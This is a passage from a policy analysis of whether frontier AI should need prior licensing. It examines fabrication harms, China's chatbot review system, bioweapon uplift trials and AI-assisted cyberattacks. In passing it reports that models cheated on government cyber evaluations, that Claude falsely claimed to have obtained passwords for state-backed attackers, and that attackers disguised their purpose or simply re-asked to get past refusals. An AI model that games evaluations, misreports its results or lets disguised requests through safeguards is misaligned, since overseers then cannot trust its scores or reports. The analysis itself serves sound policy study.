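No court has ruled on these allegations, and only some of them concern fabrication. Bad medical advice may be a false statement presented as fact, but a chatbot that encourages a paranoid user may instead be agreeing with a falsehood the user supplied. A model could score perfectly on AA-Omniscience and still do that, so a test of factual knowledge would be a poor safeguard against it.

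Consumer protection law does have an advantage over a suit like Walters's, because a state can challenge a company's practice across many customers without waiting for one victim to prove a large loss. The sums can also be large. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

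### Whether such harm needs prior permission

The documented harm from factual fabrication is frequent, mostly small, and usually discovered after it occurs. It arises in particular uses, each with someone who is supposed to check the output. A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its citations, whatever tool produced them, and a judge can fine that lawyer without waiting for an AI agency. These features favour liability, consumer protection and professional rules.

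A licence would also be hard to design. Every current model fabricates sometimes, so officials would have to choose an acceptable rate, and the obvious measure rewards the wrong thing. In September 2026 the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly every question it could not answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. An agency that licensed by hallucination rate alone would prefer the tiny model, which few people would choose for research. And a licence requirement that applied only above some level of computing power would miss small models altogether, though people can be misled by them just as well. (Fabrication can even reduce another danger, since wrong answers have hindered novices in laboratory work.)

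Supporters of prior review have a serious reply based on the number of people exposed. Suppose a model has a billion users and its false answers seriously injure one in a million of them each year. That is 1,000 people a year, most of whom would never learn why they got worse. Because these injuries would be separate incidents, they would fall outside the American definitions of catastrophic risk. Few victims would sue, and fewer could prove that the chatbot caused their injuries.

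The court record is a poor guide to this sort of harm because courts catch fabrications when an opponent checks, and a patient reading about a drug at home has no opponent. Mathematical analysis also indicates that models do worst on facts that appear rarely in their training text. These probably include facts about rare diseases and unusual combinations of medicines, where users are also least able to spot a mistake.

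Fabrication raises a different worry in infrastructure. If many hospitals or electricity companies rely on one model, they may all make the same mistake at the same time. If the model is acting on its own, it may act on a false statement before anyone reads it.

These are good reasons to investigate further, but the figure of one in a million is invented, and the real one could be far higher or close to zero. Measuring it would require comparing people who use a chatbot for medical questions with similar people who use a search engine, and following both groups to see who comes to harm. A fair count would also include the injuries a model prevents by giving good advice to people who would otherwise have had none.

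Even a high figure would not mean that every frontier model needs a licence. A medical regulator could require approval for a chatbot sold to give medical advice, and an electricity regulator could do the same for software that controls a grid, without either having to approve the underlying model for other uses. General chatbots are harder to regulate this way, because people ask them about medicine whatever the label says. For these, incident reports and outside audits of real conversations would reveal harm that no individual user can see and that a test before release might well miss.

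### China's review before release

China already reviews public chatbots before release, partly for accuracy. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. A draft published that April would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version instead requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, a duty that companies can meet.

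The review applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots open to the public. The provider assesses the service's safety and submits the results to its local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It also files the algorithm with the central office, according to *Cybersecurity 2026*, by lawyers at a Chinese firm (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Officials call both steps filing, but they work much like a licence because the provider has to complete them before opening the service to the public. The product must then display its filing number. A company that builds an application on somebody else's filed model goes through a lighter local registration.

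The system has grown quickly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, counted 64 filed services in December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 during 2025. By 28 February 2026 the total had reached 796, with 481 applications registered locally, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Prior review is therefore clearly possible at this scale. But the totals cover only services that passed review, so they don't measure refusals, waiting times or abandoned projects.

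Critics call the system censorship, and the text of the Measures supports them. The article on accuracy also requires content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids material that incites subversion or damages the country's image. Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The rules encourage such refusals, although a reviewer checking only for accuracy would have to mark them as failures. A democracy would also face this problem, because an agency that can block a general chatbot for inaccuracy has to decide what is accurate on every subject, including the government's own record. A rule limited to drug doses would leave officials much less room for abuse.

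It is also unclear how much the review improves accuracy. DeepSeek and Z.ai both develop their models under this system, but of the five models that arrowtsx.dev listed in June 2026, DeepSeek's had the highest hallucination rate (94%) and Z.ai's had the lowest (28%). A review that held all providers to a demanding standard of accuracy would be unlikely to leave such a large gap. The comparison is rough, since the benchmark measures models and the regulator reviews public services, and nobody knows what the rates would have been without the rules.

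## Testing the case from biological and chemical weapons

The evidence on AI-assisted biological weapons comes from experiments in which people or models attempt parts of the work. No epidemic is known to have started with a chatbot's help, so there is nothing like the court record of invented cases to study. A government that waited for such an epidemic would learn too late. Researchers have asked questions about biology, had people write plans and, in a few cases, put novices in a laboratory. In the largest experiments, AI helped a great deal with on-screen questions and much less, if at all, with laboratory work.

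### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, poses practical problems from virus research, some with images. An answer counts as right only if it picks out every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists, who could look up anything but could not use AI or ask colleagues, got about 22% of the questions right. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

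That result concerns a model working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models helped 57 novices with eight sets of biology problems done on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without models, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

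Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, so it compares the number of right answers per wrong answer, not the share of answers that were right. The odds rose from one right answer for every 19 wrong to one for every four or five. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold, and novices with models still got most of the questions wrong.

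The effect is still large. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, which was higher than the experts' score. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three tests with expert scores. But they were badly overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time.

Models improved scores on every test except a long virology problem. Everyone in that test had received the key scientific paper in advance, and the group without models scored slightly higher (58% against 53%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed most of the models' advantage, though an accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models also make the result harder to interpret. If they are right, part of what a novice gains from a model is help finding the right publication. The FRONTIER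 Act's exclusion for public information might cover that help.

Models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% and the assisted novices scored 25%. Many participants checked the models' answers, and some apparently rejected good ones. A trial at a model's release may therefore understate what people can do with it a year later, because they could learn to use it better.

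Safeguards did little to slow these novices. Almost 90% of those with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. The researchers inferred this largely from what participants wrote, so someone who met a refusal but never mentioned it would count as having had no difficulty. Also, only ten people answered most of the written questions, and some participants had experience testing language models, which most novices lack.

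Companies have relied heavily on knowledge tests when deciding whether a model is safe to release. In a 2025 review of those tests for the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg found that the leading models were quickly approaching perfect scores, and that the tests leave out the hands-on skill and practical complications of laboratory work. A low score used to be reassuring, because a model that knows less virology than a virologist is unlikely to replace one. A high score is much harder to interpret, because it removes that reassurance without showing that anyone could build a weapon with the model's help.

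### Written plans

Writing a plan is a harder test than answering a set of questions, because one omission can ruin every later step. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early trials, neither of which found statistically significant uplift. In 2024 the research institute RAND compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model, and OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants. Both trials used models that are now several generations old.

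Anthropic ran more demanding exercises on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and described them in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The lower of the company's two thresholds, CB-1, covers known weapons and people with basic technical training. The higher one, CB-2, covers new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 and people including moderately funded teams with expert support.

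In one exercise, biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus already described in print. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have made the attempt fail. Twelve people used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, and their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures. Ten people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos group. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 would be notable. The best protocol still contained two critical failures, so none of the protocols would have worked as written.

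Such comparisons are rough. People using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people using its successor. They had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. With about ten people in a group, one or two unusually able biologists can also shift the average. Protocols probably are getting better with newer models, but a regulator could not safely infer a precise rate of improvement from these numbers.

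Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use the model to plan a catastrophic biological agent. Outside graders judged that no plan both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. They noticed that the model would elaborate on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it, which hinders beginners more than specialists, who are more likely to recognize a bad idea.

More than a dozen specialists then tested the model themselves and graded its help from 0 to 4. The median grade was 2, for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, for advice comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model has reached the lower threshold.

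The same grades could lead to different answers under the American laws. The "expert-level assistance" in the California and New York laws resembles grade 3, and only two biologists gave a grade that high. The specialists also said that the model compressed weeks of reading into a single session. Under the FRONTIER Act, the answer would depend on whether saving that much time counts as assistance that is not publicly available.

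Other developers have published less informative trials. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection had novices plan how to reconstruct a virus, some using its new model, Beam, and others using the Chinese model Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But it also mentions a small sample and a significant outlier, and a trial too small to detect uplift cannot rule it out either. Comparing a new model with a rival's also shows less than comparing it with the internet, because the two models could be equally harmless or equally dangerous.

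### Laboratory trials

Graders can only estimate whether a plan would work, while someone who tries it in a laboratory sees whether the cells grow or die. Much of the skill in laboratory work is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and struggle to put it into words.

In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons and research centre, ran a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, they tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein fragment. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the study, reports that three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After second attempts, the model group led by one person. The trial was too small to establish an effect, but it did show one way models fail. During preparations,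 a version of ChatGPT that could watch video kept telling novices to press a red button on equipment that had none.

The main evidence comes from a much larger trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using such models beforehand.

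The participants attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core workflow: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a common laboratory virus that causes no known disease. Together these three stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff set goals but gave no technical guidance, and participants had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

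Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core workflow (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with models (5.2%). Chance easily explains a difference this small.

Almost nobody had expected this result. While the trial was running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its outcome, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions with the results and found that the virologists were the least accurate.

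| Share completing the core workflow | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when Hong and colleagues planned the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The result is less reassuring than it looks because so few people succeeded. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting many more people to succeed. If models doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to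 about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 36% of the time. It would miss even a tripling of the odds more than a quarter of the time.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis and estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. On this analysis, there is roughly an 85% chance that models help at all, and very large effects are unlikely. The result deserves less confidence than the test they had registered in advance, because they turned to this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the main comparison.

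Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group had completed 21 of them. In an attempt with no eight-week deadline, such a head start might eventually lead to more completed work.

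The models helped least with assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants who had models asked for supplies sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like. Over the summer, participants who had models came to see them as less useful, while those without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

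The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy anything or avoid attention, and were given the work as separate tasks. It was harder in others, because they had to work alone, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks. These differences apply to both groups, so they affect the success rates more than the gap between them. They could still change the gap if, for example, models are especially good at helping people find suppliers or set up equipment, which this trial did not test.

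The trial also tested models that developers have since replaced several times. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to METR, whose account comes from one of the trial's senior researchers. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. The cost is cheap by the standards of AI development, but a year is far too long for a company that has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to find out how far the quick tests can be trusted. This assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards later if a trial reveals a problem, which it cannot do after publishing a model's weights.

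No completed laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public. Reflection says its own trials are at an early stage, and Anthropic is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill. The forecasters, made more cautious by the 2025 result, expected 7% of the model group to complete the core workflow in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They have underestimated AI progress on written tests before, so their low estimates offer little reassurance.

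### Whether knowledge is the real obstacle

Aidan Peppin and colleagues made the sceptical case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They reviewed the research on language models and specialised biological design tools and found it young, often speculative, and weak in method and transparency. They concluded that the models available then posed no immediate risk, and called for better studies before anyone drew firm conclusions about later models. Some of them worked at Cohere, an AI developer with a stake in the answer, but developers also produced much of the research they criticised.

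Sceptics point out that, besides having information, an attacker must obtain the starting materials, keep cultures alive, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and find a way to spread the result, all without being caught. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed. If a lack of hands-on skill and materials is what stops attackers, even a model that answers every exam question perfectly may add very little risk.

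The Active Site trial supports this argument, because models that outscored virologists on written tests made no measurable difference to how many novices finished the work. But tacit knowledge may be a lower barrier than sceptics suppose, with or without AI. Biologists often cite growing cells as a skill that people must learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it using only the internet. This finding also weakens the case against AI models in particular, because a danger that already exists without them is not marginal risk.

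Supporters of stronger oversight reply that the trial tested outdated models. It did, and later models are better at biology. It is not known how much of that improvement carries over to laboratory work, and the gap between o3's test scores and the novices' results in 2025 is a reason not to assume that all of it does.

Machines may also take over some of the manual laboratory work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three tasks that combine biology with programming, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, a robot running instructions written by o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, assembled DNA with the expected sequence. By November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 could write and run the programs for a robot and laboratory instruments during real experiments, though researchers still designed the experiments and operated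 the bench (*LabApprentice*, 2026). A person with no laboratory is unlikely to own such a robot, so automation matters more for people who already have access to good equipment.

People with scientific training may matter more than novices. Even a large improvement can leave a novice far from a working weapon, while a trained biologist may lack only a few pieces of knowledge from a neighbouring field. The specialists who tested Mythos Preview found it most helpful where they knew least, though one cautioned that people are also worst at spotting errors there. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The announcement is evidence that trained people may try to use models this way, but it does not establish that these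 scientists intended harm or that Claude gave them anything they could not have found elsewhere.

No public laboratory trial has measured how much models help experts. METR explains that such a trial would be difficult because experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work itself could produce dangerous knowledge. The laboratory evidence is therefore strongest for novices, who are the least likely to succeed in making a weapon.

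The experiments also measured different kinds of uplift. Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers, Anthropic's graders counted errors in a protocol, and Hong and colleagues counted finished laboratory work. A model can greatly increase correct answers while barely changing how much laboratory work people finish, so a licensing rule based on uplift would need to specify which measure counts.

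### What Anthropic concludes about its newest models

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as having crossed the lower threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, places that model above CB-1 and below CB-2. Treating a model as having an ability is a precaution, as it was when the company first did so in 2025, and requires less evidence than showing that novices can build a weapon. The decision is therefore compatible with the Active Site result.

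The higher threshold has been harder to apply. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it acknowledged that on a very literal reading many models already gave expert teams "significant help", simply by making them more productive. It said it meant much greater help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and it later rewrote the threshold. By June, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment". It accepted that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold.

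It did so again for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams of specialists used the model to write research plans, none of which scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The model was very good at literature review and computation, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and often misjudged which technical details mattered.

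On these figures, the model saves experts a lot of time but doesn't give them a workable plan. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have met that threshold. He also doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before release. Both objections would apply to a licensing agency that used the same tests. Unless it was agreed in advance what result counts as a failure, officials would be making the same judgement call as the company, though without the company's commercial interest in the answer.

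Access depends on the user. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, which limits the harm. Anthropic's specialists examined biological scenarios worse than COVID-19, but for chemical weapons they looked at attacks with more than 3,000 casualties. Such an attack would still far exceed the American threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and small groups have come closer to success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people in 1995. There is less evidence on uplift for chemical weapons than for biological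 ones. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on two experts in defence against chemical weapons, whose impressions matched those of the biologists. The main obstacle to building nuclear weapons is getting material that governments guard closely, which a model cannot supply. Gupta and colleagues' planning trial at Amazon confirmed no significant improvement for nuclear weapons. Much of the knowledge needed to check a model's answers about bomb design is secret, so government laboratories are better placed than companies or universities to check them.

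## Testing the case from cyberattacks

Researchers can test whether a model can break into a computer by having it attack one they own. Nothing has to leave the laboratory, and the attempt either works or fails. Biologists can't safely run an equivalent test, so they test harmless parts of the work and estimate the rest. The evidence on cyberattacks is therefore more direct, though a test network is simpler than a real one and usually has nobody defending it.

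An attacker needs to find a flaw in a piece of software and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner never allowed. Defenders also need to find flaws in order to repair them.

### What the strongest models could do in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its cyberattack capabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the company's own tests. In one, Anthropic gave models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, had already fixed in a newer version. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The target was a stand-in for one part of the browser and lacked the layers of protection around a real one, so these exploits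 alone would not have taken over a user's computer.

The team also had the model look for flaws nobody knew about. It found thousands that it rated serious, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. Outside specialists checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This is a striking anecdote about uplift, but Carlini and colleagues don't report how often such attempts failed, and engineers at an AI company aren't typical novices.

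The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers short security puzzles and a simulated company network in which the model had to complete 32 steps to take full control. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the model and covered a second simulation, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

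| Task | Human comparison | Earlier models | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level puzzles | Typically ten or more years' experience | None solved before April 2025 | 73% solved |
| 32-step attack on a company network | About 20 hours for an expert (estimate) | Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 with the newer version |
| Seven-step attack on an industrial system | Not given | Never finished | Never finished at first, then 3 of 10 with the newer version |

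Each version had only ten attempts, so chance could explain the rise from three successes to six on the company network. The first completions of the industrial attack are better evidence that the newer version was stronger. Anthropic had changed the model without giving it a new name, so a scheme that tests each model only once could miss such an improvement.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. By that point the test could barely measure further improvement, because only six of its tasks took experts eight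 hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

AISI acknowledges weaknesses in these scores. In the simulated networks, the model starts with access, no defenders respond, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. In July 2026 AISI also reported cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may reflect shortcuts that a real target wouldn't have.

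Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, although sceptics had suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the model's capabilities. The estimate combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested exploit writing. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Mythos 5, which followed in June, improved modestly on Mythos Preview. It succeeded in 36.7% of runs on a test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

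Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in AI's ability to find flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, but those organisations had also just received a lot of free computing to search with. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools.

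Nearly all of these tests measure what a model does alone, which is not the same as uplift. The difference is small for a beginner, because someone who could never have carried out a 32-step network takeover gains almost all of the model's ability, provided the safeguards allow it. A government's hacking unit could have done the work anyway, so the model saves it time and staff.

### Attacks that used AI

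In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group disguised its purpose and used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in each operation.

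That percentage measures how the attackers divided the work between people and AI, not how many of the break-ins would have happened without AI. A state-backed group has skilled staff of its own. Claude also sometimes falsely claimed to have obtained working passwords, and the attackers had to check its results. The case is stronger evidence that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks than that it gives attackers new abilities. It is also hard to classify under the American definitions of catastrophic risk, which cover attacks "with no meaningful human oversight". Whether six human decisions in an otherwise automated operation count as meaningful oversight depends on what the people decided.

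Anthropic noticed the campaign, closed the accounts and warned the victims. It could not have done any of this if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

The largest theft of 2026 is a much weaker case against frontier models. In late October hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, the hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal pointed out that the tool belonged to Binance and argued that the hackers could have carried out every other step without AI.

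If Segal is right, requiring a licence for the most capable models would have done little to prevent the theft, and limiting what Binance's own tool could do might have done more. Companies give AI tools access to email, code and payments, and an intruder who takes over such a tool gets the same access, even if the model behind it is not very capable.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Either could let a stranger run programs on a vulnerable server. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for, and that a Google team found the flaws independently some weeks later, using both Google's and OpenAI's models.

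OpenAI presented this as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. But Calif, which had used only generally available models, thought its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small group of maintainers already knew of the bug in 2024. So AI may have contributed less by finding the bug than by helping to show that it was too dangerous to leave unfixed.

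Still, the defenders' lead was narrow. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the patches. British and EU cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and many websites became unavailable.

The expected wave of break-ins was slow to appear, and nobody had reported mass exploitation by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one research laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries by then. The confirmed successes were 35 break-ins on decoy servers, which a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. One security company blamed the flaws for a breach at a European government agency, then withdrew the claim.

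A more serious report appeared two days later. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) counts 25 machines and attributes the exploit, which it describes as AI-assisted, to a suspected China-linked group. This was a targeted break-in, far from the collapse people had feared. The earlier retraction is a reason to treat quick attributions with care.

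*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) examines whether security specialists had overreacted, which they were still arguing about in December. The low number of break-ins doesn't settle the question, because the flaws may have been hard to exploit reliably, or thousands of administrators may have prevented the damage by acting quickly.

A licensing rule that kept GPT-5.6 Sol off the market would have denied it to any attackers who were using it, but also to both teams that reported the flaws. A rule that covered only models stronger than those on general sale would not have affected the discovery.

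### Who gains first

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the end. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for making software safer. A developer with a good enough model could remove most flaws before releasing a program. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in this forecast because it sells the models, but they concede that attackers could gain more in the short term if companies release such models carelessly.

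The short term is difficult for defenders because finding a flaw is only the start of their work. Somebody has to confirm it, then write and test a repair, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. An attacker needs only one machine without the repair. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. PHP's repair came about two months after Calif discovered the flaw. Two weeks later, nearly 30 million servers still had not installed it, according to *PHP2Shell* by Kaspersky, which sells security products.

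Repairs also create a danger, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Working backwards from a repair to an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, but Mythos Preview did it much faster and without human help. A surge of AI-assisted repairs could therefore protect organisations that update the same day while exposing those that update every three months, as small hospitals and town water companies tend to do.

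Epoch AI's distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them matters to this balance. If older models already find flaws well, defenders lose less than it seems when a company restricts its newest model, while attackers lose the ability that improved most, which is exploiting flaws. But defenders also benefit from exploits, because a working one proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves reviewers, whose time is defenders' scarcest resource, from chasing false alarms.

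### Early access or a ban

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos Preview to large technology, security and financial companies, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. Anthropic argued that the abilities that make such a model dangerous also make it invaluable for repairing important software. OpenAI's Daybreak programme includes $1 billion of subsidised access for defenders who lack money.

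The value of a head start depends on its length. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' promised lead was disappearing faster than expected. A rival's closed model still has safeguards, so the more important date is when people can download an equivalent model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. The testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

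If that gap also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of equal capability would have been due between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because its comparison used closed models from before that spring's jump in capability. But a head start of four to seven months is short compared with the time many organisations take to replace old software.

A ban would also give defenders time, but much of it would be wasted because they could not use the model to find flaws before a foreign or open-weight equivalent arrived. A ban on cyber ability alone would be hard to write. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack computers. The skill came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, and AISI sees the same pattern across the industry, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. An agency would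 have to forbid the whole model or rely on filters, which cannot tell defenders from attackers when their requests are identical.

Supporters of prior permission can answer that early access is already a licensing system, with a company as the authority. Anthropic decided who was important enough to receive the model, and nobody could appeal. It could have sold the model to everyone instead, and a less patient competitor might do so. A law could require developers to give defenders a period of access to any model above a set level of cyber capability before its general release, and could reserve places for hospitals and utilities as well as large software companies. This would be a narrow licence with a time limit. The US government took a stricter approach in June 2026, when it restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

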